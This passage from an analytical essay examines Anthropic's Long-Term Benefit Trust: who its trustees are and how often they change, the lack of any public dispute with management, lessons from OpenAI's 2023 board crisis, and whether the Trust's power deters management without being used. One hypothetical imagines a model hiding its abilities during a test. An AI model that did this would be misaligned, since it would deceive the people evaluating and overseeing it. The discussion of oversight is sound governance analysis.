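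The larger concern is that other trustees now know a senior job at Anthropic is a possible next step, and anyone who wanted one would have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Governments often handle this risk with a cooling-off period, which stops officials from joining a company they have regulated until some time has passed. Whatever the trust agreement requires, it did not prevent Cuéllar's move. A two-year wait would remove most of the temptation, though it might put off some good candidates.

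### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the Trust, and five of them have left.

| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organization he runs |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024, for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
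| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of her term |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organizations | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of his term |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026, for a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | July 2026 | Still serving |
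| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving |

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the dates of the first two departures. None of the five people who left said publicly that they did so because of a disagreement with Anthropic.

Going by the announcements, the Trust has not had five members since December 2023, though Weinberg and Pau describe five as its usual number. It had three from April 2024 until Fontaine joined 14 months later, and it was back to three in January and again in August 2026. Stubbs's appointment on October 21 brought it to four, and the fifth place was still empty at the listing.

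A vacant seat matters most when the trustees disagree. If removing a director takes a majority vote, as appointing a trustee does, a 2–2 split would leave the director in place.

Two of the four trustees joined in the second half of 2026. Bernanke had served for about four months when Anthropic listed its shares, and Stubbs for four weeks. New trustees may judge management with fewer preconceptions, but they have had little time to learn which of its assurances to doubt. They would also depend heavily on Shah and Fontaine for the history of any dispute.

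### From AI safety to security, law and economics

Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a governance body, not an AI safety body, and that description fits its present members well. They come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none made a career in AI safety research.

The change since 2023 is smaller than this suggests, because only one of the first five trustees was a technical AI safety researcher: Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Matheny had worked on the security risks of new technologies, while Shah and Bahl ran organizations that fight disease and poverty. Robinson led one of the main groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement worry about dangerous AI.

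But the trustees have not replaced Christiano with another AI safety researcher in more than two and a half years, and no current trustee is an obvious expert in the field. In October 2026, Anthropic still told investors that the trustees were intended to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise," the same four fields it listed in its 2023 announcement.

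The trustees have explained some of their choices. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said AI was reshaping "the balance of power between nations" and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this. Anthropic gave a similar reason for choosing Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies.

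These reasons are about AI's effects on the world. A better defense of the appointments starts from the trustees' job, which is to choose directors. To do that well, they have to judge character, notice conflicts of interest and understand how powerful organizations go wrong. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make expensive and unpopular decisions quickly with poor information. That experience is closer to what a pause would demand than anything most AI researchers have done.

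Stubbs may also be a better choice for this purpose than you would expect from his field. He was on one of the teams that discovered in the 1990s that the universe's expansion is speeding up, when most astronomers expected it to be slowing down. He also serves on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. He might not spot a flaw in a test of a model, but he has spent decades deciding how much to trust surprising measurements.

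The defense is weaker for forcing a pause. Suppose the engineers disagree about whether a model hid its abilities during a test, and a Trust-elected director sides with management. Before removing the director, the trustees would have to decide whether that was a reasonable judgment or a dangerous mistake. They could ask METR, but they would still need to understand the answer well enough to defend it against Anthropic's experts.

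Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, whom the trustees elected as directors, have not made careers in AI research either, though Hastings studied computer science and worked as a software engineer before he co-founded Netflix. So neither the trustees nor the directors they elected now include a specialist who could independently assess a disputed technical claim about a model. The trustees could change this by choosing an AI safety researcher as the fifth trustee or for Kreps's seat on the board.

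The drawback of appointing such a researcher is that the field is small and many of its members know Anthropic's founders. Christiano had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and the two wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, with others including Christopher Olah, another of Anthropic's founders. Bernanke and Stubbs come from outside that circle, so the Trust has probably gained some social distance from the people it oversees, though it has lost technical knowledge.

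A trustee's field doesn't show whether they would support a pause. A national security expert might support one because a rival state could steal a poorly protected model, or oppose one because it could let China catch up. An economist might worry about sudden unemployment or about delaying the growth that AI could bring.

Christiano now helps oversee OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

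### No public dispute with management

There is no public record of the Trust opposing Anthropic's managers. As far as outsiders know, it has never removed a director, refused to approve a Risk Report or objected to a decision about a model.

The trustees' published comments have been warm. When Bahl left in January 2026, she praised how seriously the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson said he admired their commitment to it. Both may well have been sincere, but they were quoted in Anthropic's own announcement of their departure, where criticism was unlikely to appear. The comments are therefore weak evidence about whether the trustees ever disagreed with management.

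The trustees' silence has several possible explanations. They may have agreed with management on everything important, or they may have changed its mind in private. They may never have learned of the decisions they would have opposed. They may also have objected, lost and decided not to say so publicly, for instance when the board dropped the promise to pause.

The silence is weak evidence that the trustees did nothing before the listing. If they had told a director to leave, the company could have announced an ordinary resignation. Anthropic's executives did not draw attention to the Trust either. In October, Bilanz described them courting investors with rising sales and fast-improving technology while the Trust's workings remained largely hidden.

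A lack of news has been somewhat more informative since November, because listed companies in the United States generally have four business days to report that a director has left, and they must describe the disagreement if a director resigns over one. The trustees could now hardly remove a director over a pause without the public learning of the removal. But these rules don't cover the trustees, so a trustee could resign in frustration and say nothing.

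The absence of a dispute therefore doesn't prove that the trustees are too timid to act, but it also gives outsiders no example of their willingness to do so. The Trust has existed for more than three years, and in that time Anthropic weakened its main safety policy and created a rival block of votes. The best-known case of overseers acting against a chief executive happened at OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's board lost

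OpenAI's directors had more legal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board chose its own members. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. When four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, nobody had a legal right to overrule them.

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal just before the public did. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but within two days she was supporting Altman's return. On Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

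Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. The directors could have kept their seats, but they might have been left running a company with almost no employees. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

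The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It also found that they had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, carried out a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

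Anthropic's trustees could conclude from this that they should prepare better before a vote, by collecting evidence, choosing an interim chief executive and deciding what to tell the staff. Or they could conclude that a chief executive whom the staff support will win anyway, so it is better not to try. The OpenAI directors suffered personally for acting, and the people they tried to remove ended up in a stronger position.

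### What would be different at Anthropic

If the trustees wanted a pause, the directors they appoint could vote to stop a training run while leaving Dario Amodei in charge. OpenAI's staff rebelled because the board fired a leader they liked. Anthropic's employees might be angry about a halt, but many joined a company that often talks about the dangers of AI, and they would have to choose between the board and Amodei only if he refused to comply.

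The people voting would also be different. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI director who changed sides, worked every day with the people who were threatening to leave. None of the Trust's directors works at Anthropic. They would still hear from angry employees and investors, but they wouldn't see those employees at work every day.

Anthropic has a second group of overseers, the trustees, who would choose the replacements for directors in the Trust's seats. If one of those directors gave in to pressure, the trustees could appoint someone firmer, provided they had a candidate ready. Opponents of a pause would therefore have to get the trustees to give in too, or override them. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters needed only to persuade the directors to resign and agree on their replacements.

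But those opponents would have legal powers that Altman's supporters lacked. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic employees who sided with the co-founders could apparently help them end the trustees' power permanently.

Anthropic's investors and suppliers are also at least as able to apply pressure as Microsoft was. Google and Amazon supply much of Anthropic's computing capacity and develop their own AI models, and either could offer jobs to engineers who wanted to keep building. But Anthropic depends on several such partners, so no single one has as much influence over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI, and a partner that also competes with Anthropic might not mind if it paused.

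The stock market would add to the pressure. OpenAI was a private company during its crisis, which began on a Friday and was mostly over before the next weekend. Investors could sell Anthropic's shares within minutes of hearing that its board had split over a training run. Trustees without shares would lose no money directly, but reporters would ask them to justify the falling price.

Trustees who wanted to protect a pause would face much less of this, and supporting a popular chief executive takes far less courage than defying one.

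### Whether an unused power still works

The trustees' power to replace directors can influence Anthropic's managers even if the trustees never use it. If managers believe the trustees would replace directors over a reckless decision, they have a reason to avoid making one. They might consult the trustees early, drop a risky plan or pause a training run before anyone asks. Outsiders would then see a cautious company and an inactive Trust, even though the trustees' power had helped make the company cautious.

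Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is consistent with this. Its managers paused training twice on their own initiative and gave the Trust new rights over outside reviews. They may also have done so because they were worried about their models or wanted to reassure governments and customers. Nobody has reported that the trustees were involved in either pause.

The other reading is that the power is too risky to use. Trustees who feared an override, a mass departure of staff or lasting damage to a company they believe is safer than its rivals might always wait for a clearer danger. Managers who understood this would have little reason to worry that the trustees would act.

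An owner can get around a board that does act, as Unilever did with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a dispute that *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) also mentions. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, Unilever sold the Israeli business the next year to a local company that would continue the sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal. Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position because they elect most of the company's directors, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board could not choose Unilever's.

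The trustees' threat to overrule management can deter people only if they believe it, and the trustees have done little to make it believable. They found two new members for the Trust while Jay Kreps's seat on the board stayed empty, and they lost their board majority because of the vacancy. Filling the seat would not have required a confrontation, except perhaps over the extra approval that one of the Trust's seats needs. Trustees who were preparing to overrule management would probably have treated the vacancy as urgent.

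This suggests the less flattering reading but doesn't prove it. The delay may have had innocent causes, or the trustees may trust the current managers and see no need to prepare for a conflict with them. That trust could be well placed, but it would leave the trustees unprepared if the managers changed their minds.

The trustees could use smaller disputes to test their own willingness to act. For example, they could insist on an outside review that management considered unnecessary, or publish a disagreement in their annual commentary. Neither would put the company at risk or give the co-founders much reason to campaign for an override. Managers who had already lost a small argument with the trustees would more readily believe a threat to remove a director.
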